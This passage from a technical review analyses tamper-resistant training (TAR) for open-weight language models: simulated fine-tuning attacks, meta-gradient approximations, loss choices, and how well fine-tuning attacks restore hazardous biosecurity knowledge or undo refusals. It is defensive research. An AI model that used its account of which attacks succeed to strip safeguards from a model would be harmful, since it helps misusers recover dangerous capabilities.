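**Protecting ordinary abilities.** The defender now discards the copy, goes back to the weights from before the attack and computes the retain loss. For biosecurity, the retain set mixes biology passages on subjects other than cells with general instructions and answers. The loss combines the next-token loss L_LM with the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a reference model on the same text. The distance term is stricter, since a model could predict the same tokens from quite different hidden states. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this term helped keep general accuracy high.

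The paper's formula for the retain loss uses the model after Random Mapping as the reference model, but its pseudocode uses the original Llama. The choice could affect the result because Random Mapping lowers general accuracy, and training the model to match the hidden states it had after Random Mapping could preserve some of that drop.

**Updating the weights.** The defender multiplies g_TR by 4, adds g_retain, and uses the sum to update the original weights. Over 750 outer steps, the defender runs 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning and computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at every fourth one, about 12,000 times in total.

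### How one trajectory stands in for many attacks

An attacker may stop fine-tuning at any point, so the defense has to hold against short attacks as well as long ones. Tamirisa and colleagues first state the algorithm with M separate attacks sampled for each outer step. Covering every length from 4 to 64 steps in increments of 4 with separate runs would take 544 fine-tuning steps per outer step. TAR instead gets all 16 lengths from a single 64-step run.

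This works because a fine-tuning step does not depend on whether more steps follow. An attacker who uses the same data in the same order, with the same settings, and stops after 20 steps will have exactly the weights that the simulated attack had at step 20. Every intermediate point is therefore the end point of some shorter attack. This would not hold if the learning rate shrank toward zero at a planned final step, because a 20-step attack would then lower its learning rate much earlier than a 64-step one.

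The idea of using 16 points from one simulated attack comes from snapshot ensembles, which save several models from a single training run and combine their predictions. The points share their data, learning rate and early steps, so they provide less information than 16 unrelated attacks would. Each update to the weights reflects only one simulated attack, so the variety comes from making many updates. If the attacks are drawn evenly, each of the six comes up about 125 times in 750 outer steps.

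As in MLAC, averaging the loss over the trajectory removes an easy way to satisfy it without giving much protection. If the defender measured the loss only at step 64, training could produce a model that was harmful at step 20 but broke down by step 64. Measuring at every fourth step takes less compute than measuring at every step and probably loses little, because the weights move only slightly between measurements.

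### Settings

The refusal run follows the same outline with different data and a different loss. Its initial safeguard is the refusal training Meta had already given Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Setting | Hazardous knowledge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard | Random Mapping | Meta's refusal training |
| Outer steps | 750 | 100 |
| Outer learning rate η | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tamper-resistance weight λ_TR | 4 (3 for chemical security) | 0.1 |
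| Retain weight λ_retain | 1 | 1 |
| Inner steps K | 64 | 64 |
| Inner learning rates | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Inner batch size | 64 | 64 |
| Tamper-resistance loss | Negative entropy | Preference for refusals |
| Extra training at the end | None | 100 steps on harmless instructions |

The outer loop uses a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying the weights on both the tamper-resistance and retain losses by ten would change little. The ratio between the weights matters more. It is 4 to 1 in favor of tamper resistance for biosecurity and 10 to 1 in favor of the retain loss for refusal. Even these ratios are hard to compare because the two tamper-resistance losses have different scales.

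Other researchers' results for TAR may come from different code. For example, the version that Hossain and colleagues include in the TamperBench toolkit differs from the original in several ways.

### Results for hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues subjected the biosecurity model to 26 fine-tuning attacks and the chemical security and cybersecurity models to 24 each. Every attack lasted 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, and the researchers ran each attack three times with different random seeds. They did the same to four other defenses:

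- **RMU** is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.
- **LLMU** is an earlier unlearning method, which raises the model's loss on the forget set.
- **Max Entropy** trains the model to be uncertain about the next token in forget-set text.
- **Min Posterior** lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token in that text.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The WMDP columns show accuracy at release, followed by average accuracy after the attacks. Guessing would score 25%.

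| Defense | Biosecurity: MMLU | Biosecurity: WMDP | Chemical: MMLU | Chemical: WMDP | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Cybersecurity: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 → 70.5 | 68.2 | 47.8 → 47.8 | 68.2 | 46.4 → 46.4 |
| Max Entropy | 65.0 | 33.2 → 65.8 | 67.5 | 50.0 → 45.7 | 66.5 | 28.7 → 41.7 |
| Min Posterior | 65.6 | 50.4 → 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.5 → 47.5 | 66.6 | 41.8 → 41.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 → 61.3 | 67.0 | 30.1 → 44.3 | 66.1 | 27.6 → 41.3 |
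| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 67.6 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 66.8 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 56.5 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 60.7 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

In biosecurity, RMU and LLMU do about as well as TAR only before the model is fine-tuned. The undefended model scored 45.5 points above chance on the biosecurity questions. After the attacks, the RMU model scored 39.9 points above chance (88% of the undefended model's margin) and the TAR model scored 10.2 (22%). In chemical security, the attacks on TAR achieved nothing on average.

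The TAR model's biosecurity score averaged 35.2% across the 26 attacks. Eighteen attacks left the score at about 30% or lower, which is close to guessing. The other eight raised it to between roughly 43% and 68%, and the highest of these scores is nearly that of the undefended model. The average therefore describes the typical attack in this collection much better than it describes the risk from a persistent attacker.

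The undefended model's scores are identical before and after the attacks, which suggests that the researchers repeated its score at release and did not attack it. Its row is therefore a poor guide to how strong the attacks were, and some of them may have done badly for reasons unrelated to TAR. In chemical security, for example, one attack left all four of the other defended models at only 23% to 32%, so a low TAR score against that attack is weak evidence for the defense.

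TAR reduces general ability much more than the other defenses do. MMLU accuracy fell by 12.6 points for biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity, while RMU lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The biosecurity model lost 30% of its above-chance MMLU score before anyone attacked it. A developer who wanted to release a competitive model would find that loss hard to accept.

When TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. In preliminary tests, many of the other defenses kept general accuracy high after the same attacks. An attacker who fails against TAR may therefore end up with a model that is bad at most things, and the same may happen to an honest user whose training data includes some forget-set material. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that this could make TAR harder to use in practice.

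The researchers tested whether users can still fine-tune a TAR model on an unrelated subject. After two passes over a collection of economics texts, the biosecurity model's accuracy on high-school economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security model improved from 58.6% to 62.8% in economics, and its WMDP accuracy fell slightly. These runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks on knowledge. The researchers did not report results for an undefended model given the same training, so it is unclear whether the TAR models learned economics at the usual speed.

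### What each phase contributes

Tamirisa and colleagues removed each phase of the biosecurity run in turn and also tried a lower weight on the tamper-resistance loss. The table combines the results of the two experiments, again in percent.

| Biosecurity model | MMLU | WMDP at release | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
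| Adversarial training only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, λ_TR = 4 (the main TAR model) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Nearly all the tamper resistance comes from adversarial training. Random Mapping alone brings biosecurity accuracy close to chance, but the attacks then raise it to 61.6%, about the same as for LLMU. With adversarial training alone, accuracy after the attacks is 35.5%, nearly the same as with the full procedure.

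The Max Entropy defense, a second comparison, also trains for uncertainty on forget-set text, but it does so at the developer's current weights, without simulating an attack. Attackers brought it back to 65.8%, compared with 35.5% for TAR. The two methods also differ in learning rate and number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulating attacks, but a 30-point gap is hard to attribute to those other differences.

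Random Mapping lowers the released model's accuracy on hazardous questions to 28.1%. Without it, the model scored 47.3% at release and 35.5% after the attacks, so fine-tuning on hazardous text made it worse at answering those questions. The reason is that the objective applies the tamper-resistance loss only to attacked copies, and no term penalizes the released weights for answering hazardous questions well. Training can therefore satisfy the objective with a model that answers many hazardous questions correctly at release and fewer once an attacker starts to fine-tune it.

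Compared with adversarial training alone, adding the initial safeguard lowers MMLU accuracy by 7.8 points and improves the result after attack by just 0.3 points. A safeguard that did less damage to general ability might offer a better trade-off. RMU, for example, reaches 31.2% at release and loses only 1.5 points of MMLU accuracy, although Tamirisa and colleagues did not report a TAR run that started from it.

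The loss weight λ_TR sets the balance between resistance and general ability. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy after attack by 4.7 points and MMLU accuracy by 7.8. At a weight of 1, the model scored higher on MMLU than one trained only with Random Mapping, so the second phase seems to have restored some of the general ability lost in the first. The tamper-resistance gradient apparently outweighed this recovery when the weight was 4.

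The λ_TR = 1 model is the more plausible candidate for release because it keeps most of the protection and loses less than five points of MMLU accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 4 for their main results, where they aimed to show that strong resistance is possible. Two settings are too few to show how protection and accuracy trade off between them. The three repeats of each attack all target the same defended model, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the model were trained again with the same settings.

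### Results for refusal

In the refusal run, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy on answers that human raters had rejected, from a public Anthropic dataset. The defender then measures a preference loss on held-out prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The loss is low when the attacked copy still favors the refusal. After 100 outer steps, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model for another 100 steps on harmless instructions to improve its general usefulness.

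They tested it with five attacks, each making ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Each attack took about 170 or 340 steps, depending on the batch size. These attacks were shorter than the ones on hazardous knowledge and used far less data.

The comparison includes three other defenses. Representation Rerouting (RR) trains the model so that its hidden states on harmful inputs become perpendicular to the original ones. RepNoise pushes hidden states on harmful inputs toward random noise, and R2D2 trains a model against adversarial prompts. Only RR and the ordinary refusal-trained model use the same base model as TAR, since RepNoise uses Llama-2-7B and R2D2 uses Zephyr-7B. Attack success rates are in percent.

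| Model | MT-Bench at release | Attack success at release | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained Llama | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| RR | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| R2D2 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

TAR has the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, but it still answers nearly two thirds of the harmful test requests. (The paper's text gives 61.7% in one place, but both tables give 63.9%.) Its rate is 8.6 points lower than the ordinary Llama model's. However, the TAR model complies with harmful requests more than twice as often as the ordinary model before any fine-tuning, and its conversation score is 1.8 points lower out of 10. Most people who misuse an open model will probably never fine-tune it, and TAR makes the model easier for them to misuse.

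Tamirisa and colleagues regard the success rate at release as a lower priority and suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as RR. They do not explain why the rate rose. One possible cause is that the objective again applies its tamper-resistance loss only to attacked copies, so it does not directly protect refusals at release. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the biosecurity model's WMDP accuracy barely changed during its own adversarial training, from 27.3% after Random Mapping to 28.1%. Another possible cause is the 100 extra steps on harmless instructions, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

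### Why refusal is harder to protect

After a simulated attack on the biosecurity model, the defender can push the attacked copy toward total uncertainty about the next token, which leaves the attacker with very little to build on. This loss worked for hazardous knowledge, but it is unsuitable for training refusals because a model that refuses must still reply to harmful requests in fluent English, and the loss would turn those replies into gibberish.

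The preference loss requires much less, because it only compares a refusal with one particular harmful answer. A model may favor the refusal in that comparison and still give a different harmful answer when asked. Tamirisa and colleagues note that the preference loss does not necessarily keep the attacker's loss high. Fine-tuning can then still make progress on harmful answers, and the attacker has no lost knowledge to restore.

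The refusal run was also smaller, with 100 outer steps and thus 6,400 steps of simulated fine-tuning, compared with 48,000 for each kind of hazardous knowledge. Mantas Mazeika, who presented the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in an October 2024 talk, described the refusal experiments as slightly smaller in scale.

More training of the same kind might not help much, though. By the end of the 100 outer steps, the copy favored refusals in nearly every comparison throughout the simulated attacks, so the training had almost reached its target. Real attacks still succeeded 63.9% of the time. The main weakness therefore seems to be what the training targeted. Either favoring refusals in paired comparisons is a poor proxy for actually refusing, or protection against the simulated attacks doesn't transfer well to other attacks.

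The attacks may be responsible, because all five test attacks used a dataset that the defender had not trained against, whereas 20 of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model used the same cell biology collection as some of the simulated ones. But the two biosecurity attacks that used unfamiliar hazardous text also failed, leaving the model at about 24%, so new data alone does not defeat TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues did not run experiments that would distinguish between these explanations, such as testing the refusal model against longer attacks on its own training data or measuring its refusals before the final 100 steps.

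## Computing a gradient through the simulated attack

TAR computes a gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if moving the original weights would move the attacked copy by the same amount. But fine-tuning undoes some of the defender's changes and amplifies others. The exact meta-gradient accounts for this, but it needs much more memory and compute.

### The exact meta-gradient

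Consider a simulated attack of K steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate α. Suppose the defender shifts the weights by a small amount δ just before step k. The copy then begins the step δ away from where it would have been. The gradient that it follows also changes, by Hₖ₋₁δ, where Hₖ₋₁ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at θ′ₖ₋₁. After the step, the shift has become

$$(I-\alpha H_{k-1})\,\delta$$

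where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each step of the attack multiplies the shift by another such factor. By the chain rule, the exact meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta'_K)=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta'_K)$$

The last gradient on the right is the ordinary gradient at the attacked weights. The factor next to it belongs to the last step of the attack, so the computation runs backward:

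```
run the attack, keeping θ′₀, …, θ′_{K−1}
v ← ∇L_TR(θ′_K)
for k = K, K−1, …, 1:
    v ← v − α · H(θ′ₖ₋₁) v
the meta-gradient is v
```

TAR measures its loss at 16 points along each attack. One backward pass would still be enough, because the defender could add each point's gradient to v when the pass reaches it.

### Hessian-vector products and storage

A Hessian for a model with eight billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so no computer could store it. The backward pass only needs its product with v, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction v. For a small number ε,

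$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta'+\varepsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta')}{\varepsilon}$$

Software normally computes this product by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. The software differentiates the dot product of ∇L_harm and v as it would any other function. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient.

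Storage is the bigger problem. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic differentiation of a whole training run stores the intermediate results of every operation. That takes terabytes even for a toy model that recognizes handwritten digits. The backward pass above goes through one training step at a time, so it only has to store the state of the model before each step.

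Even those states need a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Llama-3-8B takes up 16 GB, and the 64 copies from one simulated attack take up about a terabyte. The AdamW optimizer also keeps two running averages for every weight, and saving those too would triple the total. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total.

MLAC's model was small enough to avoid this problem. Sixteen copies of BERT-tiny take up about 280 MB at four bytes per weight. Henderson and colleagues used the software library higher, which can differentiate through an inner loop, but they do not state whether they kept the Hessian terms. MLAC learns the adversary's learning rate, but a first-order method can do that too, so this doesn't show whether the terms were kept.

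### The first-order approximation

Replacing every factor I − αHₖ with I leaves only ∇L_TR(θ′_K), the gradient at the attacked weights. The defender then needs no Hessian-vector products and can discard each state of the attack once it has computed the next one.

Tamirisa and colleagues reach the same formula by another route. They write the attack as

$$\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\text{attack}'(\theta)$$

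where attack′(θ) is the attack vector, the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They then use a straight-through estimator, a technique for operations that are hard or impossible to differentiate. The program runs the operation normally but ignores its effect when it computes the gradient. Here, that means treating the attack vector as a constant, so the derivative of attack(θ) is I. The assumption is that an attacker who started from slightly different weights would make exactly the same changes to them.

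This often works in ordinary meta-learning. Finn and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as the exact version of MAML, and *MetaMix* (2020) also describes the drop in performance as small. But MAML's inner loop usually takes only a few steps, compared with TAR's 64, so the error has less time to build up. MAML's inner and outer loops also both lower the same kind of loss, while in TAR they work against each other.

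### A quadratic example

The size of the error is easiest to see when the attacker's loss is a simple bowl:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta')=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,(\theta'_i-c_i)^2$$

Here cᵢ is the attacker's ideal value for weight i, and hᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to cᵢ by 1 − αhᵢ, so after K steps

$$\theta'_{K,i}-c_i=(1-\alpha h_i)^K(\theta_i-c_i)$$

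If the defender moves weight i by one unit, the attacked weight moves by (1 − αhᵢ)ᴷ units. Suppose K is 64. In a steep direction, where αhᵢ is 0.1, this factor is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.0012, so the attack erases almost all of the change. In a flat direction, where αhᵢ is 0.001, the factor is about 0.94, so nearly all of the change survives.

First-order training uses a factor of 1 in both cases. If the tamper-resistance loss slopes equally in the two directions, the defender moves the released weights equally far in each, but the movement in the steep direction barely changes the attacked copy. The slope there is therefore nearly the same in the next round, and the defender can keep pushing the weights the same way. Moving the attacked weight by one unit in that direction would require moving the released weight by about 850, and only the retain loss counteracts such a large change.

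A first-order step falls further short of the best step of the same length when more directions are steep. With one steep and one flat direction, it lowers the loss after the attack 71% as much as the best step does. With 99 steep directions and one flat one, it lowers that loss 11% as much.

First-order steps go in the right direction in this example because all the factors are positive. But they can be far too small when the curvature is negative, meaning that the loss bends downward like the top of a hill. If αh is −0.1, the factor is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446. A small change by the defender would then have a much larger effect on the attacked copy, but the first-order approximation leaves this factor out.

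The example probably overstates the error in TAR, whose simulated attackers use AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. AdamW scales updates by the size of recent gradients, so a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At TAR's higher learning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁵, that limits the movement to roughly 0.0026 over 64 steps. An attack can't fully undo a larger change, however steep the loss is in that direction. The first-order approximation also assumes that a weight's movement doesn't depend on where it started, which is nearly true while the weight is still moving steadily toward the attacker's preferred value. The assumption fails once the weight reaches that value, because the attack then brings nearby starting points to about the same place.

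### What the missing term would do

In the quadratic example, the defender cannot change the curvature because it is the same everywhere. A real network's curvature varies with its weights, so a defender could search for weights from which the attacker's training goes badly. First-order training omits part of the gradient that would guide this search.

The missing part already appears in an attack of one step. Let g_harm and g_TR be the gradients of the two losses at the released weights, and H_harm and H_TR their Hessians. For a small learning rate, the loss after the attack is approximately

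$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta-\alpha g_{\text{harm}})\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta)-\alpha\,g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{TR}}$$

and its gradient is approximately

$$g_{\text{TR}}-\alpha H_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{harm}}-\alpha H_{\text{harm}}\,g_{\text{TR}}$$

The dot product measures how the attacker's step changes the tamper-resistance loss. If the product is negative, the step raises that loss and helps the attacker. The defender wants to increase the dot product and can do so by changing either gradient. The term with H_TR changes the defender's own gradient, while the term with H_harm changes the attacker's by shrinking it or turning it in a less useful direction.

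First-order training keeps the H_TR term, because it computes the gradient at the attacked weights, but drops the H_harm term, so its updates contain no direct information about how to change the gradient the attacker will follow. In a longer attack, the attacker's path also depends on how its gradient changes from step to step, so the exact meta-gradient would push the weights toward curvature that slows the attack. First-order training might still reach such weights, but only as a side effect.

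### Why the outer batch must be held out

The defender should measure the tamper-resistance loss on text that the simulated attacker did not train on. If both gradients come from the same passages, their dot product partly reflects how well the copy memorizes the wording. The defender could then improve the loss by making those passages hard to memorize, even if the copy still recovered the underlying knowledge. With separate passages, the dot product mostly reflects learning that carries over from one text to another, which the defender wants to block.

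A first-order method has another problem if the attacker trains on a small dataset for many epochs. Once the copy fits those examples almost perfectly, the gradient on them is close to zero, so the defender gets little training signal. TAR's entropy loss has the same problem, since the gradient of entropy also vanishes as a model becomes certain of the next token.

Tamirisa and colleagues held out part of each forget set because of a 2018 finding by Nichol, Achiam and Schulman. The TAR paper does not include a run without this split. The split may matter less in TAR than in few-shot learning, because a 64-step attack on the cell biology collection uses each passage at most once, which gives the model little opportunity to memorize any.

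### Truncated backpropagation and Reptile

A defender who can't compute all K factors could keep the last m and replace the rest with I, which is called truncated backpropagation. This is the first-order approximation when m = 0 and exact when m = K. The defender needs to store only m states, but has to assume that the earlier steps hardly change the effect of moving θ.

That assumption is poor when the defender is optimizing the starting point. Truncation is easier to justify for a parameter such as the learning rate, which affects every step directly, so the last few steps already contain part of its effect. The released weights influence the end of an attack only through its first step. Strictly cutting off the early steps would make the gradient with respect to those weights zero, so the defender has to replace the missing factors with the identity matrix I.

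Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in the same 2018 work, has no outer gradient at all. It fine-tunes a copy on a task and moves the original weights part of the way toward the result. A defender could reverse this and move them away:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\epsilon\,(\theta'_K-\theta)$$

For plain gradient descent, this amounts to summing the attacker's gradients along the path and taking a step uphill. The defender can therefore use it only to raise the attacker's loss, not to optimize a separate tamper-resistance loss such as TAR's entropy loss or its preference for refusals. MLAC, SOPHON and TAR do not use Reptile.

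### Implicit gradients and ResAlign

A third approach ignores the path of the attack and uses only its end point. It assumes that the attacked weights minimize the attacker's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the released weights:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2$$

A larger γ lets the attacker move further. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero:

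$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta'-\theta)=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to θ shows how θ′ responds to a change in the released weights. The meta-gradient x is then the solution of

$$(I+\gamma H)\,x=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

where H is the Hessian at the attacked weights. The defender does not have to store any earlier states.

Implicit MAML (iMAML), a meta-learning method from 2019, adds the penalty to the inner loop so that the assumption can hold. A defender can also add it to a simulated attack, but a real attacker has no reason to use it. ResAlign, introduced by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, fine-tunes the copy without the penalty and adds it only when computing the gradient. They argue that this is reasonable for diffusion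 models, which need only small changes to learn a new subject or style.

The table shows the result of each method on the quadratic example with K = 64. The implicit gradient uses γ = 64α, which makes it agree with the exact gradient when the curvature is small.

| Method | Factor at αh = 0.1 | Factor at αh = 0.01 | Factor at αh = 0.001 | States to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0012 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 64 |
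| First-order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated, last 8 steps | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 8 |
| Implicit | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1 |

The implicit gradient comes closest to the exact one and keeps only one state, but this assumes that the defender can solve the equation for x. ResAlign starts from x₀ = 0 and repeats

$$x_{j+1}=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')-\gamma H x_j$$

five times. The first result, x₁, is the first-order gradient, and each later round uses a Hessian-vector product to correct it. The corrections converge only in directions where the size of γh is below 1. At γh = 0.5, five rounds give a factor of 0.69, close to the correct 0.67. At γh = 2 they give 11 instead of 0.33. This may be one reason why Li, Gu and colleagues found training less stable with a larger γ, which they attribute to greater variance in the estimated gradient.

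They set γ to 1, which doesn't match all of their simulated fine-tuning. With γ = 1, the equation for the minimum holds only if the weights have moved by the full length of the gradient at the end point. Plain gradient descent for 30 steps at their highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, would move the weights by only about 0.003 times a typical gradient. In such runs, the implicit formula greatly overestimates the influence of curvature, and the first-order gradient could be more accurate. Setting γ to 1 is more plausible for their runs with Adam, which can move the weights much further when gradients are small.

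### Exact gradients at larger scale

Recent methods compute exact meta-gradients with less memory. Engstrom and colleagues developed an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only some of the states from a training run and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. For a 64-step attack, a defender could save the state at the start of every eighth step, then rerun the last eight steps, go backward through them, delete their states and continue with the previous eight. The defender would hold about 16 states at once, or 256 GB of weights for Llama-3-8B instead of a terabyte. For longer runs, REPLAY divides the segments again, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

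*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduced MixFlow-MG, an algorithm that differentiates through the inner gradients using less than a tenth of the memory of standard implementations and up to 25% less time.

Neither group presents tamper resistance as an application. In the closest experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered a small part of an image classifier's training data to make the trained model as inaccurate as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier method had lowered it only to 91%. A defender also wants someone else's training to fail, but can change only the starting weights, not the data.

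Computing the exact gradient may not be enough. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. One possible cause is the growth shown in the quadratic example, where a factor of 1.1 per step reaches about 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 steps. The researchers got useful gradients by changing the training setup, such as by using a wider network, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its final outputs. A defender has less freedom to make such changes because the network is usually already trained, and an attacker can choose a training routine that the defender's changes do not cover.

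An exact gradient would also cover only the simulated steps. A defender who differentiates through 64 steps learns nothing directly about step 500. In the quadratic example, even the flat direction's factor falls from 0.94 at step 64 to 0.61 at step 500.

### Evidence on the first-order error

The most direct test comes from Li, Gu and colleagues, who tried the first-order approximation in early trials of ResAlign. They were training Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, not to produce sexual images. Their main measure was the share of images that a nudity detector flagged for 931 test prompts. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, a collection of images made by ordinary users, the detector flagged 16% of images from the model trained with the first-order gradient and 7% from the model trained with the implicit gradient. It flagged 36% of the original model's images before any fine-tuning.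 Training took about 50 minutes with the first-order gradient and 58 with the implicit one.

This is good evidence that the choice of gradient can matter, but it does not show that the implicit gradient was more accurate. Li, Gu and colleagues could differentiate exactly through at most three fine-tuning steps on one 80 GB GPU, and they did not report how close either approximation came to the exact gradient. The implicit version may have worked better for another reason, such as putting more weight on curvature than the exact gradient does.

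Their theoretical explanation doesn't settle this either. They define the harmful loss so that it is low when the model is bad at producing harmful images. They show that if fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, the expected rise in this loss is proportional to the trace of its Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. ResAlign should therefore favor flat regions, where fine-tuning does less damage to the safeguard. But this argument assumes that the movement doesn't depend on the starting weights, as the first-order approximation does, so it applies equally well to first-order training.

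The comparison also used harmless fine-tuning data, so it tested whether users would weaken the safeguard by accident, which is easier to prevent than a deliberate attack. When Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished ResAlign model on sexual images with a loss designed to push it away from its released weights, the share of flagged images rose to about 24%. They did not report the same test for the first-order version.

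The gradient also contributed less to ResAlign's protection than varying the simulated fine-tuning did. In a separate experiment with harmless fine-tuning, adding the implicit gradient to ordinary unlearning lowered the share of flagged images from 22.7% to 18.3%. Varying the data in the simulated fine-tuning lowered it further to 3.2%, and also varying the optimizer, learning rate and other settings lowered it to 1.9%.

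The evidence for language models is indirect, because Tamirisa and colleagues did not compare TAR with a version that used the exact meta-gradient. Their training does show that first-order updates can achieve the defender's goal on the simulated attacks, since the copy eventually stayed close to maximum uncertainty at every inner step. Negated cross-entropy failed because it raised the attacker's loss only in the first few inner steps, as one would expect if the defender were making changes in steep directions that the attack soon erased. But switching to the entropy loss solved the problem without changing the approximation, so the first-order error can't be the whole explanation.

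It follows from the mathematics that first-order training wastes effort in steep directions and misses chances to change the attacker's gradient, but that this matters for language models is still an inference. Researchers could test that inference on a small model by training one version with each gradient against the same 16-step attacks, then fine-tuning both on new harmful data.

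## Choosing the loss that the defended model must satisfy after the attack

The tamper-resistance loss defines what counts as a failed attack. A defender can require the attacked copy to predict harmful text badly, to be uncertain about it, to prefer refusals or to stop working altogether. The choice can determine whether training works. Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR for 750 outer steps with two different losses, and only one stopped the simulated attacks.

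### Cross-entropy and entropy

The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. MLAC reverses the sign of this loss, so the defender's reward grows without limit as p approaches zero.

TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the copy spreads its probability over all the tokens it could write next:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

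Entropy does not depend on which token is correct, and it cannot exceed ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, which is about 11.76 for Llama-3.

A vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, is enough to show the difference. Suppose A is correct. The model computes a raw output, or logit, zᵢ for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradients of the two quantities with respect to the logits are

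$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_A)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-p_i(\ln p_i+H)$$

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The table applies these formulas to three possible states of an attacked copy.

| State of the copy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
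| Recovered | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.94 | −0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.41, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 | −0.99, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04, −0.13, 0.04, 0.04 |

Of the three copies, the confidently wrong one is the defender's best result when measured by cross-entropy and the worst when measured by entropy. It got its high cross-entropy by boosting B, so an attacker can remove much of that loss just by teaching it that B is wrong. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* that unlearning methods sometimes do the same thing, raising the logit of a token that already dominates instead of lowering the logit of the unwanted one. MLAC's calibration step guarded against the two-label version of this problem.

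The losses also differ in which steps produce the largest gradients. The cross-entropy gradient has norm 0.35 in the recovered state, 0.87 in the uniform state and 1.39 in the confidently wrong state. If a defender averages reversed cross-entropy over the inner loop, the largest gradients therefore come from steps where the attack is already failing, and the smallest from steps where it has succeeded. The entropy gradient has norm 0.47 in the recovered state and zero in the uniform state, so its larger gradients come from steps where the defense still needs to improve.

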